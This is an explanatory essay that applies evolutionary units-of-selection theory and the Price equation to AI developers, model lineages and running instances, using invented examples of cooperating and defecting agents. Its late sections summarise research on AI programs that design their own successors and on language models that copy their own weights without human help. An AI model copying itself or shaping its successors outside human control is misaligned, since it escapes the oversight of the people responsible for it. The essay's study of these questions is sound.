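# Units and levels of selection among AI developers, model lineages and running instances

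## What makes something a unit of selection

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of descendants because of them. A unit of selection is any kind of thing whose members do all of this. Organisms are the familiar example, but biologists have also proposed genes, cells, groups and species, and they and philosophers of biology have disagreed for decades about which of these qualify. Cells sit inside organisms and organisms inside groups, and a level of selection is the level of such a hierarchy at which the differences in success arise. These terms can also describe artificial intelligence, where people copy models, alter them and abandon the ones that do badly, and where the organisations that make the models compete with one another.

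An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, and copying the file copies the model. A developer (an organisation that trains and releases models) produces the weights by adjusting them over an enormous body of examples. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short, that starts from finished weights and changes them somewhat, producing a new model with a known ancestor. The ancestor and all the models derived from it form a model lineage. To use a model, someone loads the weights onto a computer and supplies a prompt, the text of instructions or questions to which the model responds. Each running copy, with its own prompt, conversation record and any memory it keeps, is an instance. A prompt can greatly change what an instance does, but it doesn't change the weights.

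Suppose a developer releases a model and doubles its customers in a year. Outsiders fine-tune the weights into several thousand specialised versions, and millions of instances are running at any moment. There are several ways to decide which of these is the gene, the organism and the group. The weights could be the genes, each instance an organism and the developer a sort of colony. But one could just as well call the model the organism and its instances the cells, or say that the developer's methods are what passes from one generation to the next and the models are short-lived bodies. Each reading gives a different count of offspring, and so a different prediction about which traits should spread.

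### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations. While all three hold, the population will evolve.

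A herd of deer shows why each condition has to be there. Leave sex aside and give every deer a single parent. Half the herd is fast and half is slow. The fast deer escape more predators and leave 1.2 offspring on average, the slow ones 0.8, and every fawn runs exactly as well as its parent did. If *p* is the share of fast deer now, and *a* and *b* are the average numbers of offspring of fast and slow deer, the share in the next generation is

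*p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*

which comes to 60%, and a generation later to about 69%. Now remove the conditions one at a time. If every deer is equally fast, *p* is 1 and stays there, however many deer the wolves eat. If fast and slow deer leave equal numbers of offspring, *a* and *b* cancel and the herd stays half and half. And if speed depends on the grazing in a fawn's first summer and has nothing to do with its parent, the fast deer still out-reproduce the slow ones, but to no effect, because their fawns are no faster than anyone else's.

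Lewontin's conditions require no particular mechanism of inheritance, and he named cultural transmission as one that would satisfy them. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. By the same reasoning, firms in a market that is growing for all of them could be under selection. Lewontin also noted that the principles still describe a possible process if "individual" is replaced with "population" or "species".

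His smallest example is an RNA molecule. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with its chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme, and occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the ratio of mutant to original increases about 35-fold over twenty minutes. Without the chemical, both double every minute, so the difference in fitness depends on the environment as well as the molecule.

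Selection can also act at several levels at once. Lewontin described a gene variant in the house mouse that ends up in more than half the sperm of males that carry one copy. Some forms of it kill mice that carry two copies, and other forms leave them sterile. When a sterile form takes over a small population completely, that population dies out. So selection among sperm favours the variant, while selection among mice and among populations works against it. Lewontin was nonetheless wary of his own framework. He complained of "virtually a complete absence" of direct verification for selection on units other than the individual organism, and of how readily biologists accepted it anyway. Describing something so that it meets the three conditions is much easier than showing that selection on it has changed anything.

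The conditions are not quite sufficient either, although Lewontin called a later version of them sufficient. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample, adapted from Robert Brandon, in *Evolution and Natural Selection* (2014). In a population of two large and two small individuals, the large pair leave three offspring, two large and one small, and the small pair leave one small offspring. Size varies, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and the large individuals out-reproduce the small ones three to one. Yet the next generation again has two large members and two small, because imperfect inheritance lowered the average size by exactly as much as selection raised it. The Price equation, an identity for the change in a trait's average, has separate terms for these two effects. In the same way, a family of AI models could win customers in every generation and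 still lose the trait that won them, if its makers train each successor away from it.

Lewontin's conditions require that some variants leave more offspring than others, but that difference can be accidental, in which case most biologists call the resulting change drift. One common remedy is to define fitness as a propensity, so that an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, however many it actually leaves. Godfrey-Smith regards this step as optional and is a little suspicious of the standard line between selection and drift, since accidents have causes too. Whether to define fitness this way hardly matters for billions of bacteria, but it might matter a lot for a handful of competing firms.

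### Replicators, interactors and two further questions

When selection makes a herd of deer faster, it can be described as acting on the deer or on the genes that make them fast. Richard Dawkins argued in the 1970s that debates about units of selection should be about genes, or more generally about replicators, his word for anything that gets copied. He called bodies vehicles, because they house replicators and help propagate them. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull objected that Dawkins had given replicators two separate roles, copying themselves and influencing their own survival. Hull kept "replicator" for an entity that passes on its structure directly, and proposed "interactor" for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. A fast deer is an interactor and her genes are replicators. Spiegelman's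 RNA is both, because the enzyme copies the same molecule that resists the inhibitor.

Dawkins distinguished germ-line replicators, which are potential ancestors of an indefinitely long line of copies, from dead-end replicators, which are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* gives the example of a chicken, where the DNA in an egg is a germ-line replicator and the DNA in a wing is a dead-end one. Similarly, an AI developer may keep one copy of a model's weights for further training and load thousands of others onto servers, where they answer customers until someone switches them off. It is unclear whether all those copies should count equally as descendants.

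Inheritance can run through a computer file on both Daniel Dennett's and Godfrey-Smith's accounts, so a set of weights that moves between machines as a file can have descendants. The exchange that Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) published on Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* includes a test case that Dennett put to Godfrey-Smith. Two people have their genomes sequenced. A program shuffles and combines the sequences as sexual reproduction would, a laboratory builds DNA from the resulting text, and the DNA goes into a human egg. Dennett held that the child is their offspring because what parents transmit is information. Godfrey-Smith agreed that it is their offspring but rejected Dennett's reason. On his view, the child is their offspring because structure in one generation is re-created in the next, by whatever route.

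The philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd thinks the argument over "the" unit of selection has lasted so long partly because people are asking different questions. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised 2024), separates four: what the interactor is, what the replicator is, what the beneficiary is (whatever gains from the process in the long run), and which entity bears the adaptations that selection produces. Dawkins's answer to the third is the replicators, because organisms die and lines of copies can persist.

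The word "adaptation" is ambiguous. Selection made dark peppered moths more common in industrial surroundings, but dark moths had existed before. Darwin's finches accumulated changes over many rounds of selection until they had beak shapes that no ancestor had. Lloyd calls the finches' beaks engineering adaptations and the moths' colour only a product of selection. In her judgement, the most common mistake in this field is to find that selection acts on some entity as a whole and conclude that the entity must have adaptations of its own.

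Lloyd's distinctions resolve some disputes. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, hold that interactors, not replicators, are the causal unit of selection. Dawkins can accept that bodies are the interactors and still insist that genes are the beneficiaries. The biologist John Maynard Smith agreed with Lloyd that much of the confusion came from writers using the same terms in different senses, and feared that it would not end easily. The same confusion can arise with AI. Someone who says that AI companies evolve may mean that companies succeed or fail as wholes, that rivals copy their methods, or that companies acquire features that benefit the company. Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself support the others.

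### More and less Darwinian populations

All this assumes that one can tell parents from offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2009) points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that heritability and fitness depend on this distinction, which is often hard to draw in living things. Hundreds of quaking aspen trunks can rise from one root system, and some biologists, who count only genetic individuals, see a single large tree that has grown. Janzen applied the same reasoning to dandelions, whose seeds are clones of the plant that shed them. He regarded a scattered clone as one large plant without a trunk, so a dandelion whose clones cover a county has grown but has no offspring. A million instances running on identical weights pose the same difficulty, since they could be a million offspring or one model grown large. Groups raise a different problem. When a buffalo herd grows and splits,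 it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have, and the same kind of question arises when a company splits in two.

Godfrey-Smith treats this as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. He places each population in an imaginary space whose axes are the properties that matter for selection, so populations can be paradigm cases, marginal ones or anything in between. Four of these properties recur in discussions of AI.

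Fidelity of copying comes first because if offspring resemble their parents too loosely, adaptations are lost faster than they build up. But perfect copying would leave no new variation to select. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich apply Godfrey-Smith's scheme to Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will evolve by natural selection. They cite a mutation rate for the cells of complex organisms of at most about one per ten billion base pairs copied per generation. For AI, they ask whether variation would come from copying errors or deliberate changes by designers, and whether it would arrive in small steps or large leaps.

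The size of the steps matters because of the smoothness of the fitness landscape. A population can improve step by step when small changes in a trait cause small changes in success, but it gets stuck on whatever arrangement it has reached when they cause large swings.

Dependence on intrinsic traits is the degree to which an individual's success comes from its own characteristics. For example, a deer's long legs are intrinsic, but whether lightning strikes it is not. If success depends little on intrinsic traits, the outcome is close to drift, even when individuals differ greatly in how many offspring they have.

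In the book, reproductive specialisation belongs to a companion space for things that reproduce and whose parts also reproduce, such as animals made of cells. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book, lists it there with two other measures, which are how narrow a bottleneck each new individual passes through and how well integrated that individual is. In an animal, only the germ line leads to the next generation. A liver cell's descendants die with the body however vigorously the cell divides, so a cell's long-term future depends on its position in the body and hardly at all on its own qualities. Godfrey-Smith says that the evolution of bodies has "de-Darwinized" the cells inside them. For AI, the corresponding question is whether anything that happens to a running instance can affect the weights of a later model.

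O'Connor doubts that anyone could place real populations in such a space. A landscape that is moderately smooth everywhere may have the same average smoothness as one that is half flat and half jagged, yet selection would run quite differently on them. Godfrey-Smith anticipated trouble with measurement and was content with scores of high, intermediate and low, but these don't help here because it isn't obvious which landscape should score higher. O'Connor concludes that the spaces are still useful as a large-scale picture. It seems fair to use them the same way for AI, to find where a population falls short of the clear biological cases without giving it coordinates.

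### The candidates

Four kinds of thing in the AI industry could plausibly be units of selection, and for each there is more than one way to identify offspring and count success.

| Candidate | Possible parent and offspring | Possible measure of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | An instance and the further instances it starts, or those that receive its prompt or notes | Copies started |
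| Model lineage | A base model and the models that people derive from it | Number of derived models, or later share of use |
| Developer | A company and the same company later, or a company and the firms its former staff found | Later market share, or number of new firms |
| National ecosystem | A country's AI sector and the same sector some years on | Later share of the world's AI activity |

Three questions apply to every row. What varies among the members, and are the differences large enough to affect how they fare? What do descendants inherit, by what route, and how faithfully? Which members survive or spread, and is that because of the traits they pass on or for some other reason, such as a lucky launch date or a rich parent company?

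The rate of turnover also matters, because selection has few chances to act among things that rarely die or reproduce. A table in the Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) lists a high rate of turnover for genes and a very low one for species. Running instances can start and end within seconds, whereas national AI sectors may not have had time for a single generation.

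## The Price equation and selection at several levels

An instance runs inside a developer, and a developer operates inside a country, so a trait can spread at one of these levels while becoming less common at another. Biologists analyze such cases with an equation that George Price published in 1970 and extended to nested groups in 1972. The equation compares two populations, usually parents and offspring, and splits the difference in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

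### Deriving the equation

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and the version here follows Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Number the members of the parent population. Member *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population, has the trait value *zᵢ* and has fitness *wᵢ*, its number of offspring. With *w̄* for average fitness, the share of the offspring population that descends from member *i* is

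*q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄*

The label always refers to the parent. If member *i* is a fast deer, *q′ᵢ* counts all her fawns, including any slow ones, and *z′ᵢ* is the average speed of those fawns. The change in the population's average is then

*Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ*

Adding and subtracting *Σ q′ᵢzᵢ* and regrouping gives

*Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)*

Replacing *q′ᵢ* with *qᵢwᵢ/w̄* turns these sums into standard statistical quantities, and the result is the Price equation:

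*Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄*

*Cov(w, z)* is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more offspring. *E* is the average over all parents, and *Δz* is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own.

The covariance part is the selection term. It measures the change due only to differences in how much each parent contributes to the next generation, with every trait value held fixed. The remainder is the transmission term, which covers every way offspring differ from their parents, including mutation and a change in the food supply that makes all the fawns slower. This term weights each parent by its fitness, so a parent without offspring adds nothing to it.

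In the counterexample to Lewontin's conditions, which has two large and two small individuals, the two terms cancel. With large scored as 1 and small as 0, each large parent leaves 1.5 offspring on average and each small one 0.5, so average fitness is 1 and the selection term is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. But a third of the large parents' offspring are small, so the transmission term is ½ × 1.5 × (−⅓) = −0.25.

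Nothing in the derivation depends on what the members are, so they can be groups. The trait of a group is then the average *Z* of its members' traits, its fitness is their average fitness *W*, and the change inside a group is itself a change in an average, to which the Price equation applies again. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the whole change becomes

*Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E[Cov(w, z) inside each group]/w̄*

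The between-group part is positive when groups with more of the trait grow faster. The within-group part is positive when, among members of the same group, those with more of the trait reproduce more. If copying is not exact, the individual transmission term returns as a third part. Repeating the step for groups of groups would extend the method to instances within developers within nations.

### Two developers

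This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms of the Price equation behave. Suppose developers A and B each run 100 agents, meaning instances that carry out tasks on their own. Some agents cooperate by spending part of their time repairing tools that all of their developer's agents use. An agent's fitness is the number of agents in the next round that copy its prompt and settings, and all copies are exact.

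At A 80% of the agents cooperate, and at B 20%. An agent's fitness is

*w = 1 + Z − 0.2z*

where *Z* is the fraction of cooperators at its developer and *z* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, an agent that doesn't cooperate. One more cooperator raises *Z* by 0.01, which gives each of the 100 agents at that developer an extra hundredth of a copy, or one whole copy between them. The cooperator pays 0.2 for this and gets back only its own hundredth.

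| | Developer A | Developer B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Cooperators at the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
| Fitness of a defector | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Agents after one round | 164 | 116 | 280 |
| Cooperators after one round | 128 | 20 | 148 |
| Share of cooperators after one round | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

The share of cooperators falls within both developers, because a defector always leaves 0.2 more copies than a cooperator at the same developer. Yet the overall share rises from 50% to 52.9%, because developer A, which has most of the cooperators, now supplies 164 of the 280 agents.

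The Price equation gives the size of each effect. Average fitness is 1.64 at A, 1.16 at B and 1.4 overall. Each developer differs from the overall average by 0.24 in fitness and 0.3 in cooperation, so the covariance between developers is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and dividing by 1.4 gives a between-group term of +0.051. Inside each developer, the variance of *z* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and cooperating lowers fitness by 0.2, so the covariance is −0.032, and dividing by 1.4 gives a within-group term of −0.023. Before rounding, the two terms add up to +0.0286, which is the rise in cooperation from 50% to 52.9%.

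At the level of whole developers, the same −0.023 can also be described as a transmission term, because A began the round 80% cooperative and passed on a workforce that was 78.0% cooperative. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, uses throughout the equivalence that selection at a lower level looks, from the level above, like imperfect inheritance.

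The group-selection theorists Sober and Wilson compared this kind of reversal, in which a trend holds in every subgroup but reverses in the total, to Simpson's paradox. In the standard example, women had a lower overall rate of admission to graduate study at Berkeley, but not department by department, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, considers the comparison poor. At Berkeley a third factor, the choice of department, made the total misleading. In a model like this one, cooperation itself makes a group grow, so the overall rise reflects a real causal effect.

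### When cooperation spreads

The numbers 1 and 0.2 can be replaced by any benefit *b* and cost *c*, so that fitness is *1 + bZ − cz*. The covariance with *z* is then

*Cov(w, z) = b Cov(Z, z) − c Var(z)*

The average of *z* inside a group is *Z*, so *Cov(Z, z)* equals *Var(Z)*, the variance between groups. Write *F* for the between-group share of variance, *Var(Z)/Var(z)*, and the expression becomes

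*Cov(w, z) = Var(z) × (bF − c)*

Cooperation therefore spreads when *bF* exceeds *c*. In the example, the variance between developers is 0.3² = 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so *F* is 0.36. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, *bF* is 0.36 and cooperation spreads.

*F* measures how much cooperators are grouped with other cooperators. When it is 0, every group has the same mixture, and cooperators share their benefits with defectors as readily as with one another. When it is 1, each group is uniform, no defector benefits from cooperators, and the rule reduces to *b* > *c*.

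Mixing the groups lowers *F* without changing the benefit or the cost of cooperation. If the developers exchange 25 randomly chosen agents each, A loses about 20 cooperators and gains 5, leaving A with 65% cooperators and B with 35%. The variance between them falls to 0.15² = 0.0225 and *F* to 0.09, below the 0.2 required for cooperation to spread. After one round, A is down to 62.0% and B to 31.4%, and overall cooperation has fallen from 50% to 48.0%. The between-group term is still positive, at +0.013, because A still outgrows B, but the within-group term is now −0.033. Any copying of agents or methods between real developers would also lower *F*.

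Even if every copy stays with its developer, cooperation's advantage in the original example doesn't last. If the same fitness formula holds round after round, cooperation rises from 52.9% to 55.7%, 58.0%, 59.5% and 60.2%. By the fifth round A runs 86% of all agents. The developers are still very different, but so little of the population is at B that *F* has dropped to about 0.18. In the sixth round cooperation begins to fall. Once A has displaced B entirely, there is only one group, so *F* is 0 and only the within-group term remains. Defectors inside A are still copied more than cooperators, as they were from the beginning, and cooperation declines towards zero.

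New groups could restore those differences. If founders join at random, *F* among the new groups is on average one divided by the number of founders. At these costs and benefits, random founding would therefore help only if each new developer began with fewer than five agents. Biologists reached similar conclusions about animals in the 1960s. Martins and Nomura (2026) list the conditions that critics such as John Maynard Smith thought group selection would need: small groups, little migration, high relatedness inside groups, and groups that die out or reproduce at different rates.

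Selection can also favour an intermediate level of cooperation. Frank's 2011 paper includes a model in which each individual can compete with its neighbours to any degree between 0 and 1. An individual that competes harder gets a larger share of its group's output but reduces that output. Selection settles at a degree of competition equal to 1 − *F*, which would be 0.64 for the original developers and 0.91 for the mixed ones.

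Selection can also run at different speeds at the two levels. In the example, each round of copying among agents is also a round of competition between developers. If agents went through fifty rounds of copying for each round of competition between developers, the within-group effect would act fifty times as often as the between-group effect. Frank takes his test from the biologist George Williams, who held that selection shapes hereditary information only if its effect is several or many times the information's own rate of change. The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen applied the idea to sexual and asexual species. Asexual species grow faster at first and keep arising from sexual ones, but they go extinct more often and split into new species less often. If they arise at rate *μ* and selection between lineages removes them at rate *s*, their share settles near *μ/s*. By the same reasoning,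 competition between developers could maintain a trait that each developer tends to lose, but only if developers that lose the trait fail faster than others lose it.

### Two ways to count a group's success

In the example, a developer's fitness is the output of its agents. A had 100 agents and now has 164, so its fitness is 1.64. But A has not reproduced, and there are still two developers. Fitness could instead be counted as the number of new developers each one has produced.

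Damuth and Heisler distinguished these two kinds of multilevel selection, usually called MLS1 and MLS2, in 1988. MLS1 concerns changes in how common different kinds of individuals are, and groups matter because they affect their members' fitness. MLS2 concerns changes in how common different kinds of groups are, and a group's fitness is its number of daughter groups. In an example Gardner takes from the philosopher Samir Okasha, one group has twelve offspring that form four groups of three, and another has twelve that form three groups of four. The two groups are equal when offspring are counted, as in MLS1, but the first does better when daughter groups are counted, as in MLS2.

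For AI developers the two counts could differ much more. A company that doubled its agents while nobody left to found another firm would have an MLS1 fitness of 2 and an MLS2 fitness of zero. A failing company whose staff left to form four start-ups would have low MLS1 fitness and very high MLS2 fitness. The first company might spread its agents' traits, while the second might spread its way of organising a company.

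Biologists can find both MLS1 and MLS2 in living things, but MLS1 is easier to find. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* simulates altruism among individuals that form colonies. Selection within colonies tended to work against altruism, so altruism could persist only if selection among colonies made up for it. The paper measures both effects with the MLS1 version of Price's equation. *The role of the ecological scaffold*, a study of altruism in microbes, also uses MLS1. It notes that researchers often impose MLS2 artificially, though MLS2 does apply to some natural processes, such as the transitions in which groups become individuals.

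Gardner proposes to abolish the distinction. He would measure success by reproductive value, the expected long-term contribution to later generations. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members', so the twelve offspring give the same total whether counted singly or in groups. The measure also ignores growth that leaves no long-term descendants. Ordinary tumour cells, like liver cells, die with the body and have no reproductive value. The facial cancer that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting has some, because it can outlive its hosts.

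Gardner's solution works because everything in biology that contributes to future generations carries heritable material, and a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. A developer passes on some things that none of its agents carries, such as its contracts and hiring practices. A sum over agents leaves these out, so the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 remains useful for developers. Gardner also notes that a group may have no meaningful fitness as a whole if its members belong to different classes, as male and female wasp larvae inside one caterpillar do. A developer that runs coding agents alongside customer-service agents might have the same problem.

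### Contextual analysis and two hard cases

Price's between-group term is positive whenever groups with more of a trait grow faster, whatever the reason. Suppose *z* is 1 for agents that are better at their work and 0 for the rest, an agent's *z* has no effect on its neighbours, and fitness is *1 + 0.5z*. Developer A has 80 good agents out of 100 and grows by 40%, while developer B has 20 out of 100 and grows by 10%. Price's partition assigns 0.045 of the total covariance of 0.125, or 36%, to selection between developers, although no agent's fitness would change if it moved to the other developer.

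Heisler and Damuth introduced an alternative for such cases in 1987 under the name contextual analysis. It fits individual fitness to two predictors at once, the individual's own trait and the average trait of its group:

*w = β₁z + β₂Z + remainder*

The coefficient *β₂* measures how much the group affects an individual whose own trait stays the same. On this view, selection at the group level exists only if *β₂* differs from zero. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating among males in separate pools, used contextual analysis out of concern that Price's method could count a by-product of individual selection as group selection.

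For the developers with better agents, *β₂* is zero and contextual analysis detects no group selection, which seems right. The method does worse when every developer is guaranteed the same output. Suppose each gets enough computing power for exactly 100 agents in the next round, however its agents behave. A cooperator still leaves 0.2 fewer copies than a defector beside it, so fitness is *1 + 0.2Z − 0.2z*. Neither developer can outgrow the other, so Price's between-group term is zero. But an agent at A does better than an identical agent at B, because its rivals for the fixed number of places are mostly cooperators, which compete weakly. So *β₂* is 0.2, and contextual analysis detects group selection for cooperation even though the two groups stay the same size.

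| Covariance of trait and fitness | Original example | Better agents only | Equal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price: between developers | +0.072 | +0.045 | 0 |
| Price: within developers | −0.032 | +0.080 | −0.032 |
| Contextual: own trait | −0.050 | +0.125 | −0.050 |
| Contextual: developer's average | +0.090 | 0 | +0.018 |
| Total | +0.040 | +0.125 | −0.032 |

Both methods always give the same total, since they divide the same covariance, but they assign different shares of it to the group. Each method gives a sensible answer in one hard case and a strange one in the other.

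Biologists have drawn different lessons from this. Gardner argues that contextual analysis never describes group selection in the traditional sense, because it always takes the individual as its unit and explains individual fitness. Frank thinks it makes no sense to treat the methods as rivals, since one can put any regression for fitness into Price's covariance, including contextual analysis. Both points are fair, but neither settles whether selection acts on AI developers. That depends on why a developer grows. If the same agents would leave as many copies under another developer, then the developer only contains good agents and is not an interactor in the sense of the previous section.

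### Kin selection and group selection

Kin selection, another standard explanation of altruism, makes no reference to competition between groups. A gene for helping can spread because the relatives who receive the help tend to carry the gene too. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as *rb > c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper. Gardner derives the rule from Price's covariance by regressing fitness on an individual's own trait and on its social partners' trait. Relatedness is then the slope of the partners' trait against the individual's own. If the partners are the whole group, that slope is *F*, which is why Hamilton's rule has the same form as *bF > c*.

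The two-developer example can therefore be read as kin selection, with a relatedness of 0.36 between agents at the same developer. This relatedness requires cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance, but it does not require the agents to share an ancestor. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* identifies this positive assortment as the requirement that the two theories share.

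Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection are the same process described in two ways, and that the fierce argument between their supporters was "largely over nothing". *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* describes the Price equation as a useful way of displaying what happened over one generation, but not as a model. It also questions calling one of the equation's terms "selection at the group level", because the equation's accounting starts from individual organisms.

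*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviews 94 studies of group and multilevel selection models, of which 68 substantively discuss equivalence. Of these 68, 12 accept it without qualification, 3 reject it, 14 accept the mathematical equivalence but hold that the two accounts explain different things, and 39 say that it depends on the case or the assumptions. The exact proportions are uncertain because one person classified all the studies and the search covered only papers with "model" in the title or keywords. Flat rejection seems to be rare, at least in this literature.

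There is little to dispute in the arithmetic when the fitness formula is as simple as *1 + bZ − cz*, and each accounting gives +0.040 for the two developers. But as the hard cases show, two accountings can give the same total and still imply different causes, and someone who wants to encourage cooperation needs to know the causes. Keeping agents at separate developers raises *F*, while improving the shared tools raises *b*. These are very different policies, even though they might have the same effect on the total.

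### What an identity leaves open

The derivation of the Price equation makes only one assumption about the world, that offspring have parents, so the equation can't be wrong, but it also can't predict anything by itself. The biologist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly this advice, because it defines winning, and that the Price equation defines selection in the same way. Frank had already called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995. He defends it as a notation that makes some patterns easier to see, and says it is the wrong tool for many problems.

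Applying the Price equation to one round therefore doesn't determine the result of the next. Following the two developers past the first round required assuming that the fitness formula stayed the same, that copies never moved and that nobody added agents from outside, none of which comes from the equation. If the benefit of shared tools had halved after the first round, *bF* would have been below 0.2 and cooperation would have started falling immediately.

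Newcomers are a particular problem in applying the equation to AI, because a developer can train a model from scratch, and the agents that run on it may have no parent in the previous population. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the equation in 2009 to allow for offspring without parents. If a tenth of the agents in the next round were newcomers and none of them cooperated, cooperation would fall to 0.9 × 52.9%, or 47.6%, even though selection favoured it. Offspring with several parents, such as a model made by merging two others, are easier to handle, since Frank's version assigns each parent a fraction of the offspring.

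Luck is a harder problem, because the covariance counts all offspring that appeared, including those that appeared by accident. Defining fitness as a propensity avoids this, but it requires an estimate of the expected number of offspring, which is nearly impossible to make with two developers. Any difference in growth between A and B gives a non-zero covariance with every trait on which they differ, so if A grew because it secured cheap electricity, its growth would still count as between-group selection for cooperation. Gardner describes a similar effect in animals, where a useless gene spreads because it happens to be in individuals that are well off for other reasons. He separates out such cases by comparing only individuals in similar circumstances, which requires many individuals.

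The generality of the algebra is clearest in work that applies it to machine learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the fact that a covariance is a slope multiplied by a variance. For the two developers, the slope of fitness against cooperation is 0.16, which is *bF − c*, and the variance is 0.25, which gives the familiar 0.04. Frank calls the slope a force and the variance a metric, because the variance determines how far a given force moves the average. He calls the transmission term a bias, adds a term for random noise and writes

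*Δθ = Mf + b + ξ*

where *θ* is the list of average trait values, *M* the metric, *f* the force, *b* the bias (not the benefit of cooperation) and *ξ* the noise.

As the members of the population become more alike, the slope approaches the gradient, the direction in which performance improves fastest, and the formula describes step-by-step changes to a single list of numbers. Neural networks learn this way. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and moves the weights along it, so it uses force and noise. Methods with momentum add a bias by carrying over some of the previous movement. Adam, a widely used variant, also adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which gives it a changing metric. Newton's method, which is much older, gets its metric from the curvature of the performance function.

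Frank presents this as a way of dividing up change and explicitly not as an empirical hypothesis. A single model in training has no rivals, parents or offspring, yet its changes fit the same formula as changes in a herd of deer. So if a change in AI systems fits the Price equation, or looks like natural selection when written in that form, that is no evidence that selection among models or companies caused it. Anyone making that claim still has to check that Lewontin's conditions hold.

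A prediction needs assumptions about who sets fitness and who controls inheritance. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) states them for AI systems that design their own successors. The theory assumes that people set fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, while the programs control transmission by determining what those descendants are like. If every descendant were an exact copy, average fitness would rise each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. But a program that designs its successor could produce one quite unlike itself, and then the transmission term can outweigh the selection term.

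In Harris's minimal case, each program designs a single successor, so selection has no variation to act on and fitness can take any path, including one that falls to zero. To prove that fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach, Harris has to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Neither assumption comes from the Price equation, and real AI systems might not satisfy them. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, so it can't yet address cooperation among them.

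## Running instances

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 instances of one model, shuts down the 9,000 that perform worst, and starts nine new copies of each survivor. The weights don't change, because the original instances and their replacements all load the same file. A farmer who bred from the best tenth of a herd, by contrast, would expect the next generation to be different.

In the Price equation, let *z* be any trait that the weights alone determine, such as the value of one particular weight. Every instance has the same value, *k*, so

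*Cov(w, z) = E(wk) − E(w)k = 0*

for any fitness values *w*. A trait that doesn't vary can't covary with anything, however unevenly the instances multiply. The transmission term is zero too, because copying a file doesn't change it. If instances of two different models compete for the same servers, the weights do vary, but all of that variance lies between the models (*F* = 1), so selection on the weights is then selection among models.

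Some running copies differ slightly from the original, since operators often round the weights to save memory. But they make each rounded version from the original file, so rounding errors don't build up from copy to copy.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that might copy themselves without human help. An agent with access to its own weight file could start new instances from it, but would replicate without evolving. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower mutation rates. In organisms, chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep the rate above zero, but nothing similar does so when a file is copied.

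Hintze had to prevent file copying to get heritable variation. Each small model in the experiment writes out a text that is both the program for training a new model and that model's training data. Mistakes in writing out the text are the mutations. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and none of the mutants could reproduce. When Hintze added comments to the text, which the program never runs, a mutant with a garbled word in a comment passed the error on to all 20 of its offspring.

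### Body cells and the germ line

The division of an animal's cells into germ line and body goes back to August Weismann in the nineteenth century. Biologists have since refined it, and *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025) calls it a simplification, but it provides a usable test. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) states the test for John von Neumann's design of a self-reproducing machine, which copies a description of itself and builds its offspring from that description. A change to the description reappears in the offspring, but damage to the machine does not.

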